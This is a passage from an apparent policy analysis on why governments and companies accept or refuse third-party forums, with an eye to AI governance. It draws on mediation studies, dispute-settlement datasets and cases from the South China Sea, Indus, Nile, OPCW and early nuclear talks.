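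Welsh and a colleague found a possible reason when they interviewed participants in 14 mediations between parents and school districts over special education. Nobody could impose a settlement on the parents, but many said they had no control over the outcome. One parent recalled hearing several times what the district could do if the talks failed. The district's representatives were more likely to feel in control, and one mentioned being free to leave at any time. The freedom to refuse a settlement is worth less to a party that would do badly without one. A small country and a leading AI company would both keep formal control over their decisions at a purely voluntary forum, but that control would protect the company far more.

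The closest evidence on companies is a survey of Fortune 1000 firms by David Lipsky and Ronald Seeber (1998). Shestowsky reports that these firms strongly preferred mediation to procedures based on facts and law, such as arbitration. They are a better guide to an AI developer than undergraduates are, though a firm in a commercial dispute usually wants to avoid paying money, while an AI developer would want to avoid a finding that its product endangers the public. Such a finding could lead to regulation and many more lawsuits, so a developer would probably be at least as wary of procedures like arbitration as these firms were.

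### Balanced panels that look biased

Even if a forum does everything right and its panel is balanced, the parties may still think it is against them. In the weeks after the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, 1985) recruited 144 Stanford students and showed them 36 minutes of American network news about it. Sixty-eight of the students were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views. They mostly watched in mixed groups and then answered questions about the same six segments.

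| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

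Each side thought that the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues give two explanations, which have different implications for a panel. One is that both sides see the same content but compare it with different ideas of the truth. A report that gives each side equal space seems unfair to people who are sure that the facts are mostly on their side. The other is that the two sides notice and remember different content. The counts of favourable and unfavourable references support this, because the students disagreed about what was in the same tape.

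More information may not reduce the bias people perceive. Within both groups, students who said they knew more about the crisis also saw more bias. Delegates to an AI forum and their advisers will usually know the subject well and have strong views on it, so they could be more suspicious of a balanced report than the public is.

The experiment shows that at least one partisan group was wrong about the same set of facts, and that both were confident the coverage hurt their side. It does not show that the coverage was balanced. The neutral students rated it 3.8, on the anti-Israeli side of fair, and agreed closely with the pro-Israeli students about the number of favourable and unfavourable references, so one side may have been more mistaken than the other.

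The effect does not appear everywhere, however. Vallone and colleagues had first telephoned 160 registered voters just before the 1980 US presidential election, and 66% of them thought the media had been fair. Of those who did see bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. But when the researchers later showed individual articles to supporters of Carter and Reagan, the supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. A technical forum on a subject that few people feel strongly about might therefore avoid the problem, at least until a finding threatens someone's business.

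Under the attendance rule, a party decides whether to attend based on its own estimate of the chance of an adverse finding, which may differ from the real chance. In the example with parity, the party attended because it estimated this chance at 0.2, and it would refuse if its estimate rose above 0.28. If two rivals each estimated 0.3, both would stay away even if the real chance was only 0.2 for each of them.

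Parity may help here as well. Anyone can check it by counting seats, while a report's balance is a matter of opinion. Each party would also have someone it trusts on the panel to tell it that the discussion was fair. The students in the Beirut experiment had nobody like that in the newsroom. This is an inference, because the students rated journalists and did not have to decide whether to cooperate with them.

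A related problem, reactive devaluation, affects the proposals that a forum produces. It is the tendency to think less of an offer because the other side made it, and Lee Ross, one of the researchers on the Beirut study, also worked on it. In the best-known experiment, Americans in the 1980s judged a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. They thought much better of the plan when told it came from President Reagan than when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They liked it almost as much when the researchers attributed it to unnamed analysts as when they attributed it to Reagan.

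This is one of the better arguments for having a convening body. An idea that Washington would dismiss as Chinese, or that OpenAI would dismiss as Anthropic's, might survive if a chair proposed it. But both sides have to see the chair as neutral, and the Beirut experiment shows how easily a third party can fail at that. If the Americans think a chair is passing on Chinese ideas, the chair's name on the draft won't help. Discounting a rival's offer can also be sensible, since rivals usually propose what suits them and the offer therefore carries some information about who gains from it.

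### Counting what governments accepted

Political scientists who study consent between states rely on lists of past disputes. The Issue Correlates of War project, begun by Paul Hensel, records disagreements over territory, maritime zones and rivers. Its researchers look for explicit claims by official government representatives, then for each peaceful attempt to settle them. They sort the attempts into direct talks, non-binding help from a third party, and arbitration or adjudication. They also score the stakes, for example by whether people live on the land or it contains resources.

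Jacob Bercovitch and his colleagues compiled a dataset of conflicts since 1945 and the attempts to manage them. For each mediation attempt, it records the mediator, what the mediator did and the outcome, from an offer that produced nothing to a full settlement. Because it includes only conflicts that were already serious, it provides little evidence about disputes that never became dangerous. Hensel's project also includes quiet claims, but only on selected subjects. Neither dataset was designed to cover disputes over a technology, and neither treats a company as a party.

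Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon used the claims data to study when states agree to a binding settlement. They found that arbitration and adjudication were more successful than other methods at ending claims, but that states were reluctant to use them, particularly when the stakes were high. This fits the theory that states want to keep control over decisions that matter to them. It also suggests that accepting a weaker mandate to win governments' consent has a drawback, because the procedures they accept most easily are less likely to end the claim.

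Gent and Shannon argue that bias affects a third party's success partly through the role that the disputants allow it. States may let a biased outsider mediate, since they can reject its proposals, but they have good reason not to let it decide the dispute. How much neutrality matters may therefore depend on the third party's mandate. The more power a forum has over a party, the more that party should care about who sits in it, and a body that can only host talks has the most freedom in choosing its members.

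Todd Allee and Paul Huth (2006) studied the opposite case, in which a government prefers a judgment. A leader who gives up land in direct talks has to defend the choice at home, but one who loses it in court can blame the judges, which Allee and Huth call political cover. In the territorial disputes they studied, governments were more likely to choose a legal ruling over negotiated concessions when they were more accountable to domestic opponents and when the territory mattered more to the public.

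If they are right, an adverse finding is not always a loss. In the attendance rule, L could be small or even negative for a government that already wants to concede and needs an excuse. The same could be true of a company that wants to delay a product but fears its investors' reaction. The statistics cannot confirm this motive, because no dataset records what a leader privately hoped the judges would say. Democracies might also go to court because they are used to settling arguments by law. And political cover helps only if the party was already willing to give something up.

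High stakes appear to have opposite effects in these two lines of research, but the studies make different comparisons. Gent and Shannon ask whether states with a claim give up control of the decision at all, and a state that hopes to win by other means has no reason to. Allee and Huth study leaders who have to choose how to make a concession. A government that does not intend to restrain its AI developers is closer to the states in Gent and Shannon's research, whatever the public thinks.

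All of these lists rely on written records, so an offer of mediation that a foreign ministry turns down by telephone may never enter the data. Suppose researchers know of ten offers and states accepted eight. The acceptance rate looks like 80%, but if states also refused 30 offers in private, the true rate is 20%. The missing cases are probably the ones most relevant to a forum that expects resistance, because an experienced diplomat sounds out the parties first and drops the idea if the answer is no.

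Success rates have a similar problem, because states decide which disputes to submit. Imagine 50 easy disputes, of which any method would settle 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which any method would settle 20%. If states send 20 easy disputes to a court and the other 80 disputes to mediators, the court will settle 16 of its 20, or 80%. The mediators will settle 24 of their 30 easy disputes and 10 of their 50 hard ones, or about 43% overall. The court's success rate is almost twice the mediators', although both are equally effective at settling each kind of dispute. Researchers can adjust for measurable sources of difficulty, such as the value of the land, but not for a state's private willingness to compromise.

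## Cases refused over mandate: seas, rivers and chemical weapons

Some governments have explained at length their reasons for turning a forum down, reasons that statistics rarely capture. In four disputes, over the South China Sea, the Indus, the Nile and chemical weapons in Syria, a government objected mainly to a third party's powers. All four involve an objection, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments accept similar forums without complaint. But they show what each government was still willing to accept, which helps in judging whether its stated objection was sincere.

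### China and the South China Sea tribunal

States that join the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea accept that another member can take some kinds of dispute to arbitration without their agreement. The Philippines brought such a case against China on 22 January 2013. It asked for rulings on the status of several reefs, the conduct of Chinese vessels, and China's claim to the waters inside its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the South China Sea. China returned the papers on 19 February and never sent anyone to represent it.

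The *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014) gives China's reasons. It deals only with the tribunal's mandate and takes no position on the merits. Its main argument was that the case was really about who owns the islands, which the convention does not cover. A state's rights at sea depend on the land it owns, so China thought the arbitrators would have to decide which islands were Chinese before they could say how much sea China could claim. China accused the Philippines of having "cunningly packaged" a quarrel over territory as a question about the convention.

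China also cited promises to negotiate that the two governments had made in a 1995 joint statement and in a 2002 declaration with other Southeast Asian states. It admitted that neither text expressly ruled out arbitration but argued that the repeated promises had the same effect. This argument is hard to reconcile with another passage of the paper, in which China denied that the two sides had ever negotiated about the subject of the case. As a fallback, China cited its 2006 declaration excluding disputes over maritime boundaries from compulsory arbitration, which the convention allows.

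The arbitrators replied in October 2015, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015). The PCA, an organisation in The Hague, administered the case but did not decide it. The arbitrators accepted that the two countries disputed who owned the islands, but thought they could decide the Philippine claims without settling that. Whether a reef is above water at high tide, for example, does not depend on who owns it. They held that the promises to negotiate would have stopped the case only if they had clearly excluded the convention's procedures. They also distinguished between deciding what waters an island is entitled to and drawing a boundary where two countries' waters overlap. They accepted jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' 15 claims, postponed the question of jurisdiction over seven more until they had heard the full case, and asked the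 Philippines to clarify the last one.

China tried to influence the case without joining it. In late 2013 its ambassador in London asked to meet the tribunal's president, and the tribunal reminded both sides not to contact its members privately. A year later China sent the arbitrators its position paper but insisted in a note that this did not count as participation. Its ambassadors in The Hague later wrote the arbitrators six letters. China refused to attend, but it still supplied its main legal arguments, and the arbitrators treated the paper and the early letters as a formal challenge to their jurisdiction.

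China's absence did not mean the Philippines won automatically, because the convention does not allow default judgments. According to the final award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the arbitrators gave China notice of every hearing and sent it the transcripts. They also asked the Philippines 26 further questions and hired their own experts on hydrography, coral reefs and navigation to test its evidence.

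As the ruling approached, China gave more prominence to its complaint about who had appointed the arbitrators. Shunji Yanai, the Japanese president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, had chosen four of the five. China's vice-minister for foreign affairs, Liu Zhenmin, argued that Yanai should have stayed out of the case because China and Japan had their own disputes in the East China Sea, according to the International Business Times' *China questions neutrality of The Hague judges day before ruling*. A commentary in China Daily (2016) added that China had no arbitrator of its own to protect its rights.

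Under the convention's rules, China could have named one arbitrator and had a say in choosing three others. It did neither, so the Philippines asked Yanai to make the appointments, as the rules provide. He first picked Chris Pinto of Sri Lanka to preside. Pinto withdrew within a month because his wife was a Filipino national, according to China Daily, and Yanai replaced him with Thomas Mensah of Ghana. The other four members came from Germany, Poland, France and the Netherlands. Even before Pinto left, a law blogger writing in Opinio Juris' *Game On! ITLOS President Appoints Final 3 Members of Philippines-China Tribunal* (2013) was surprised that Yanai had chosen nobody from East or Southeast Asia.

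*The South China Arbitration*, a later legal article, argues that the panel was beyond serious criticism because its members were leading experts on the law of the sea. Their expertise doesn't resolve the concern about regional loyalties, but a different panel would probably not have persuaded China to take part, because China had rejected the case on 19 February 2013, more than a month before Yanai appointed anyone.

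After the ruling, Liu also asked who had paid the arbitrators and suggested, "Maybe by the Philippines or other countries". Opinio Juris' *China's Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs Casually Slanders the South China Sea Arbitral* (2016) criticises these remarks as an insinuation of bribery. The Philippines had paid China's share of the costs as well as its own, because China refused to pay. This is a practical weakness of tribunals that rely on the parties for money, since a party that stays away can leave its rival with the whole bill and then complain that the rival is funding the judges.

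The arbitrators ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016. In Collinson's (2026) summary, they rejected the legal basis for China's claims where these went beyond what the convention allows, and found that some Chinese conduct had violated Philippine rights. China declared the award null and void and still rejects it. In July 2026 it dismissed Manila's commemoration of the tenth anniversary (Teng-Westergaard, 2026, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*). Fourteen governments, including the Philippines and the United States, reaffirmed the award in the *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026).

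For a party that fears an adverse finding, this is close to the worst result of refusing. China gave up its influence over the panel and got the finding anyway, and Collinson thinks the award still helps Manila protest and cooperate with partners. But China never had to concede that the tribunal had any authority over it, which it may have valued more.

### Two forums for the same dams on the Indus

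The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has three levels for settling disagreements between India and Pakistan, according to Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration*, a legal commentary. A joint commission handles "questions", a neutral expert can take certain technical "differences", and a court of arbitration can take "disputes". The World Bank, which helped broker the treaty, has a role in appointing both the expert and the court.

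In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to examine two Indian hydroelectric projects in Kashmir, Kishenganga and Ratle. It believed their design would give India too much control over water that the Indus Waters Treaty reserves mostly for Pakistan. India asked for a neutral expert instead. The World Bank paused both requests that December and let both go ahead about six years later, according to The Wire's *India refuses to recognise Court of Arbitration's order that favours Pakistan*.

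In its dispute with Pakistan under the Indus Waters Treaty, India accepted a neutral expert but refused to take part in a court of arbitration. The World Bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as the expert in October 2022 after consulting both governments, and both later signed his terms, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. India did not use its right to name two members of the court and did not attend its hearings. Its foreign ministry argued that the treaty "does not provide for parallel proceedings on the same set of issues", as Swarajya reported.

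Like China, India put its objections in a letter, which went to the World Bank. The arbitrators considered them in India's absence and decided in July 2023 that they had the power to proceed (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Award on the Competence of the Court*, 2023). According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Permanent Court of Arbitration considers its competence*, the court responded to the overlap by starting with questions of treaty interpretation that were not before the expert and leaving until later what to do about the rest.

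This is close to a controlled comparison, because the states, the treaty and the dams are the same. The World Bank helped to set up both forums, and PCA staff administer both. Both can issue binding decisions, since the treaty makes an expert's decision final on matters within his competence. India was willing to let an engineer decide narrow points about two dams, but not to let a court decide what the treaty means, which could affect every later dam on these rivers. Its refusal therefore cannot have come from a general unwillingness to lose control of the decision.

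| Forum | Who asked for it | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | India | Took part until 2025 | Took part |
| Court of arbitration | Pakistan | Refused | Took part |

The comparison is seriously flawed because India had asked for the expert itself, and may simply have preferred its own choice of forum to Pakistan's. This concern is partly offset by the fact that Pakistan wanted the court but still went before the expert, which shows that a state can accept a forum its rival requested. But Pakistan had also asked for an expert in 2015 before changing its mind, and it was the side complaining about the dams, so almost any forum that could restrict them was useful to it.

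India had also taken part in earlier cases before both kinds of forum, with different results. In 2007 a neutral expert largely approved its design for another dam, Baglihar. In 2013 a court of arbitration allowed Kishenganga to go ahead but restricted how India could flush sediment out of later dams. By 2022 India had reason to expect a better result from a neutral expert than from a court, so the comparison does not show how much of its refusal was due to that expectation and how much to its stated objection.

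In January 2025 Lino largely upheld his own competence to decide the points in dispute, as India had wanted. In April, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and put the treaty "in abeyance". The court ruled in June that it could continue regardless, and India replied that the court's rulings were "illegal, void, and non-binding", according to Kashmir Life. By November, Pakistan's foreign ministry had reported that India was no longer attending the expert's proceedings either. Lino continued without India, and in January 2026 the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) announced a revised work programme. India had argued for years that the expert was the only proper forum, so its departure shows that an acceptable mandate may not keep a party taking part once the wider relationship has broken down.

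In *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty*, Singh and Anand (2023) had already called for more water diplomacy alongside legal rulings. A court can decide a case when one side is absent, but it still depends on that side to change the dam.

### Observers who drafted an agreement on the Nile

No treaty obliged Ethiopia to discuss the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in Washington. The dam is on the Blue Nile, upstream of Sudan and Egypt, and Egypt feared that Ethiopia would fill it too quickly or hold back water in a drought. In a 2015 declaration, the three governments had agreed that they could ask for mediation if they did so jointly. The Washington talks, which began in November 2019, gave outsiders a smaller role than mediation would have. The ministers negotiated with each other, while the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, and the president of the World Bank attended "as observers"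 (US Treasury, *Joint Statement of Egypt, Ethiopia, Sudan, the United States*, 2020).

By the end of January the ministers had agreed on a schedule for filling the dam in stages and on measures for droughts during the filling, subject to a final deal. According to the US Treasury, the official statement after the next round of talks, on 12–13 February, still described the Americans and the World Bank as observers. Ethiopia attended that round but not the one on 27–28 February, where the three countries were expected to sign.

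Mnuchin went ahead without Ethiopia. He met the Egyptian and Sudanese ministers separately and then published the US Treasury's *Statement by the Secretary of the Treasury* (2020), which says the United States "facilitated the preparation of an agreement" with technical input from the World Bank. He presented the draft agreement as based on the three countries' own proposals. Bloomberg reported that he also said "final testing and filling should not take place without an agreement". *U.S. says it will keep engaging Egypt, Ethiopia, Sudan* (Shalal, 2020) reports that only Egypt had initialled the draft by then.

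Within about four months, the United States had gone from observing the talks to drafting an agreement. It had also taken a public position on the main question in dispute by telling Ethiopia not to fill its dam without an agreement. The terms of the talks gave the United States no power to enforce this position, but a statement from Washington could still hurt a country that relied on American aid.

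Ethiopia's stated objection changed over those few days. It first asked for more time, and Global Construction Review's *Tensions rise again as US-Egypt agreement on Nile dam excludes Ethiopia* reports that it cited the need for internal consultations. It complained about the American role only after Mnuchin's statement. Africanews' *Ethiopia 'disappointed' with US mediation in Nile dam dispute* (2020) reproduces a post in which Ethiopia's foreign minister called that statement "unacceptable & highly partisan". In its official reply, published in Horn Diplomat's *Ethiopia reacts to US statement on GERD talks* (2020), the government said it owned the dam and would begin filling it during construction.

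This order of events makes the case a less clear example of refusal over mandate. Ethiopia may have stayed away because it disliked the draft, or because it had not yet won support for one at home. The Americans then gave it a much stronger reason not to return.

In June 2020 Ethiopia turned to the African Union, then chaired by South Africa. Egypt took the dispute to the UN Security Council (2020), where its foreign minister and the Ethiopian and Sudanese ambassadors took part. The African Union was less able to press Ethiopia than the United States was, and it was also a friendlier host, with its headquarters in the Ethiopian capital. Ethiopia's move to the African Union changed both the host and the mandate, so it is unclear from the move alone which mattered more to Ethiopia.

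The African Union talks produced no agreement. Ethiopia started filling the dam in July 2020 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Washington suspended some aid to Ethiopia in 2020 over the lack of progress in the talks, but Ethiopia controlled the construction site and could finish the dam without an agreement.

In January 2026 President Trump wrote to Egypt's president and offered to restart American mediation. Ethiopia has less reason to accept than it had in 2019, because its dam is already working and a deal could mainly limit how it operates the dam. Its government may also remember Trump saying in October 2020 that Egypt might end up blowing up the dam. A new mediator might at least promise not to draft or publish anything without all three governments' consent, though the 2019 observers also started with a modest role.

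### The OPCW's new power to assign blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. During the Syrian civil war, it sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used them, but the mission had no mandate to name the culprit. From 2015 a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, took on that task for attacks that the mission had confirmed. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate that November, as The Trench recounts.

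Afterwards the OPCW could still confirm an attack, but nobody had an international mandate to say who was behind it. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Britain, which had accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, called a special session of the OPCW's members to close the gap.

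At the session, held from 26 to 28 June 2018, Britain and 30 co-sponsors proposed that the OPCW should identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Members defeated five amendments and then passed the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Burundi withdrew a rival draft after the result. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. Supporters made up 77% of those voting for or against, but only 62% with abstentions included, and fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members.

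AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reported Russia's objection that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW". Russia preferred to leave the question to the UN Security Council. The sponsors had to be careful on this point, and the decision itself, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), acknowledges in its opening lines the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security. But Russia had already used its Council veto to stop attribution, so accepting its legal argument would have left the gap in attribution open.

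Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship (Newstalk, *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*, 2018), but it stayed in the organisation and resisted from inside. In November 2018 members rejected a Russian-backed draft by 82 votes to 30, and Russia and its allies also challenged the budget, which members usually approve by consensus (The Moscow Times, 2018). A conference to review the treaty then failed to agree on a final document, partly because of the dispute over attribution (Sanders-Zakre, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, 2018).

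The OPCW set up its new investigation team anyway. Syria refused to cooperate with it, but in 2020 the team concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn the use of these weapons, HSToday reports. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state before.

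The majority got findings and a penalty by expanding the mandate, but it lost Syria's help with the investigations and much of the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus. The loss of cooperation may have been smaller than it looks, because Syria had already been accused of hiding weapons from inspectors.

The position changed again when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to work with the OPCW and allowed its teams to visit suspected weapons sites. The OPCW kept its full power to assign blame, but the people it was most likely to blame had left office.

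### Whether the objections were pretexts

A sceptic could argue that in all four cases the government objected because it expected to lose, and that the mandate was just a respectable legal reason. Russia's record fits this explanation best. In 2015 it voted in the Security Council to create the joint investigation, with an explicit mandate to identify those responsible, but turned against the investigation after its findings went against Syria. If Russia had believed that only the Council could authorise attribution, it could have supported renewing the investigation, since the Council had created it.

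India's record is also suspicious, because it went before a court of arbitration over Kishenganga from 2010 to 2013 but refused a similar court over Kishenganga and Ratle a decade later, although the treaty had not changed. Of China's objections, the complaint about the arbitrators is the most likely to be a pretext, since China rejected the case before it knew who most of them would be and passed up the chance to choose one.

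China excluded boundary disputes from arbitration in 2006, seven years before the Philippines brought its case, so it did not invent that objection for the case. This suggests a settled policy of keeping such disputes away from judges, more than a reaction to one weak case. The objection may still have been self-interested, since a careful government excludes the subjects on which it has most to lose.

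India's complaint about parallel proceedings also had some outside support. When the World Bank, which had no stake in the dams, paused both requests in 2016, it was worried that the expert and the court might reach contradictory conclusions. The court later rejected India's legal argument but arranged its work partly to avoid the same problem. India's objection could be reasonable even if India also had a selfish motive for raising it.

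The vote at the OPCW does not show why most of the opposing states voted no. Britain justified the special session by citing attacks in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). Britain blamed the Islamic State group for the attacks in Iraq, and North Korea, whose government is usually suspected of the killing in Malaysia, does not belong to the OPCW. So only Syria and Russia, among the 24 states that voted no, had an obvious reason to fear being blamed for these attacks. The others may have sincerely worried about turning a technical body into an accuser, or they may have been helping friendly states.

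The sceptic separates fear of losing from concern about the mandate too sharply. As the attendance rule implies, a mandate to issue findings matters far more to a government that might lose than to one that is sure of winning. So we should expect weak parties to complain about strong mandates even if the mandate is the real obstacle. For example, Syria's attitude changed after 2024, under a new government that had much less to fear from the same powers.

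For someone designing a forum, the more important question is whether the party would attend if the mandate were weaker. If its legal objection is an excuse to avoid all discussion, removing the forum's power to make findings will not persuade it to come. Ethiopia's behaviour is fairly encouraging by this test, since it attended for months while the Americans were observers and kept talking under the African Union. India's willingness to face a neutral expert suggests that it, too, objected to something narrower than outside involvement, at least until 2025. Syria had let OPCW fact-finders into the country when they had no authority to name a culprit, though it often restricted what they could see.

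China's case is less encouraging for a neutral convening body. China offered the Philippines direct negotiation between "sovereign states directly concerned", with no third party present, and the two governments set up regular talks of this kind in 2017. This shows that China was willing to talk to Manila, but not that it would have accepted a neutral host with a weaker mandate. Its stated principle might not rule out such a host. In a letter to the arbitrators in July 2015, China's ambassador in The Hague claimed a right to refuse "any imposed solution or any unilateral resorting to a third-party settlement", which leaves room for a forum that both sides request and that does not decide the dispute.

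A promise of a weak mandate may not be enough, however, because the Nile observers and the OPCW both took on stronger roles after the governments had joined. Ethiopia was free to leave the Nile talks in response. In the OPCW, two-thirds of those voting could expand the mandate against Syria's and Russia's wishes, and leaving would have meant giving up the treaty as well. A government that expects to be in the minority therefore has reason to examine a forum's voting rules as closely as its initial powers.

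## Cases refused over composition or host: nuclear talks and Swiss neutrality

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, set up in 1946, was the first forum that governments created to control nuclear weapons. It had 12 members, and the Soviet Union could count on only one of them, Poland. Soviet leaders objected to the powers that the United States wanted to give a new control agency, but much of their complaint was about who would use those powers. Similar complaints came up in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, and in 2026 when Russia refused to negotiate in Switzerland.

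### The Baruch Plan and the American majority

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no state could veto the punishment. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. Existing stocks, which only the United States had, would be destroyed within three months of ratification. The UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would keep its authority over any controls.

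A state with a veto can sit among opponents fairly safely, but a state without one needs enough allies to block decisions. In a body of 12 that decides by a majority of its members, the Soviet Union would have needed five allies to block a decision, and it had one. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky later complained that the plan would create an international trust that the United States would run through a voting majority it could always rely on.

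The final vote supports him. On 30 December the Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The US Department of Energy's official history, *International Control*, dates the vote to 31 December, but the Australians sent their cable on the evening of the 30th. Gromyko objected that the report left the control system outside the Security Council, effectively rewrote the UN Charter's rules on the veto, and did not put prohibition first.

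But America's friends among the ten argued with it about tactics and wording. TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility, and that earlier in December only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. He had to accept a Canadian amendment sending the report back to a committee. The final text still kept the ban on vetoing punishments, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Because America's friends accepted the clause that Moscow disliked most, the Soviet fear was reasonable, even if the majority was less obedient than Vyshinsky claimed.

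A better-balanced body probably would not have changed the result. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's archive, notes that in August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

The documents show the Soviet position on inspection shifting a little. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. He could accept international inspectors, at least on paper, if they worked under a body where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council never adopted the Baruch Plan, which was effectively dead by early 1947.

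### Two teams of scientists in Geneva

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals and were arguing about whether to stop testing. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to detect secret tests before diplomats negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed this idea as a delaying tactic but accepted it in May.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The West sent one team drawn from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the East sent delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. UN representatives sat at the head of the table, but no scientists from neutral countries took part. Each side had chosen its own experts, and neither could outvote the other.

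The two sides understood the word "expert" differently. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on negotiating records and interviews with participants, notes that the American delegation had no diplomats among its members and only junior ones among its advisers. The Soviet team included Semen Tsarapkin, one of the country's leading diplomats. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was crucial in deciding the Eastern position.

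The Americans balanced their team by its members' views on a test ban. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes the three scientists as an opponent of a ban (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a "neutral" chairman (James Fisk).

The conference nearly stalled over its mandate. The Soviet delegation wanted both sides to agree in advance that success would lead to a test ban, while the West wanted to discuss only detection. After two days the Soviets asked for a short delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way. Technical talks began on 4 July.

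The scientists agreed to look for explosions using sound waves in air or water, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because their seismic waves resemble those of small earthquakes, and that difficulty largely determined how many monitoring stations, or control posts, the system would need. The Soviets first proposed 100 to 110 posts. The Americans calculated that reliably identifying explosions of one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) would take about 650. When the West suggested aiming for five kilotons, the Western estimate fell to between 160 and 170 and the Soviet one rose to 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended.

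They also accepted on-site inspections when instruments could not distinguish a test from an earthquake, and some air-sampling flights over national territory. The country being overflown would supply the aircraft, but foreign observers could be on board. Scoville treats these as major political concessions in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later released.

But Scoville makes the agreement sound slightly more one-sided than it was. According to Jacobson and Stein, the conclusions on seismic detection were considerably more optimistic than the Americans' opening position. The choice of a five-kiloton threshold was also largely political, because it meant accepting a greater risk that smaller tests would go undetected. The American scientists had to make that choice without instructions from Washington.

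The meeting also affected what the two sides thought of each other. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could break in secret. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end, partly because the Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect small explosions. This is only one side's account, but Scoville had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union.

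### New data, same scientists

The seismic conclusions in the experts' report were weak because they rested on a single underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out a test series called Hardtack II. Seismic signals from five of its underground explosions suggested that small tests would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought. American negotiators presented this analysis in early January 1959, two months after diplomats had begun negotiating a treaty based on the experts' report.

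The Soviets refused for months to consider the new data. In November 1959 they finally sent their seismologists to another technical meeting, where Fisk and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov again led the two sides. This time the scientists split along national lines. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it.

The Americans and Soviets could not even agree on a formula for the strength of an explosion's seismic signal. For an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons, the Americans calculated a seismic magnitude of M = 3.65 + log Y, while the Soviets left out some of the data and calculated M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. Each whole unit of magnitude means a tenfold increase in the size of the recorded wave.

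| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

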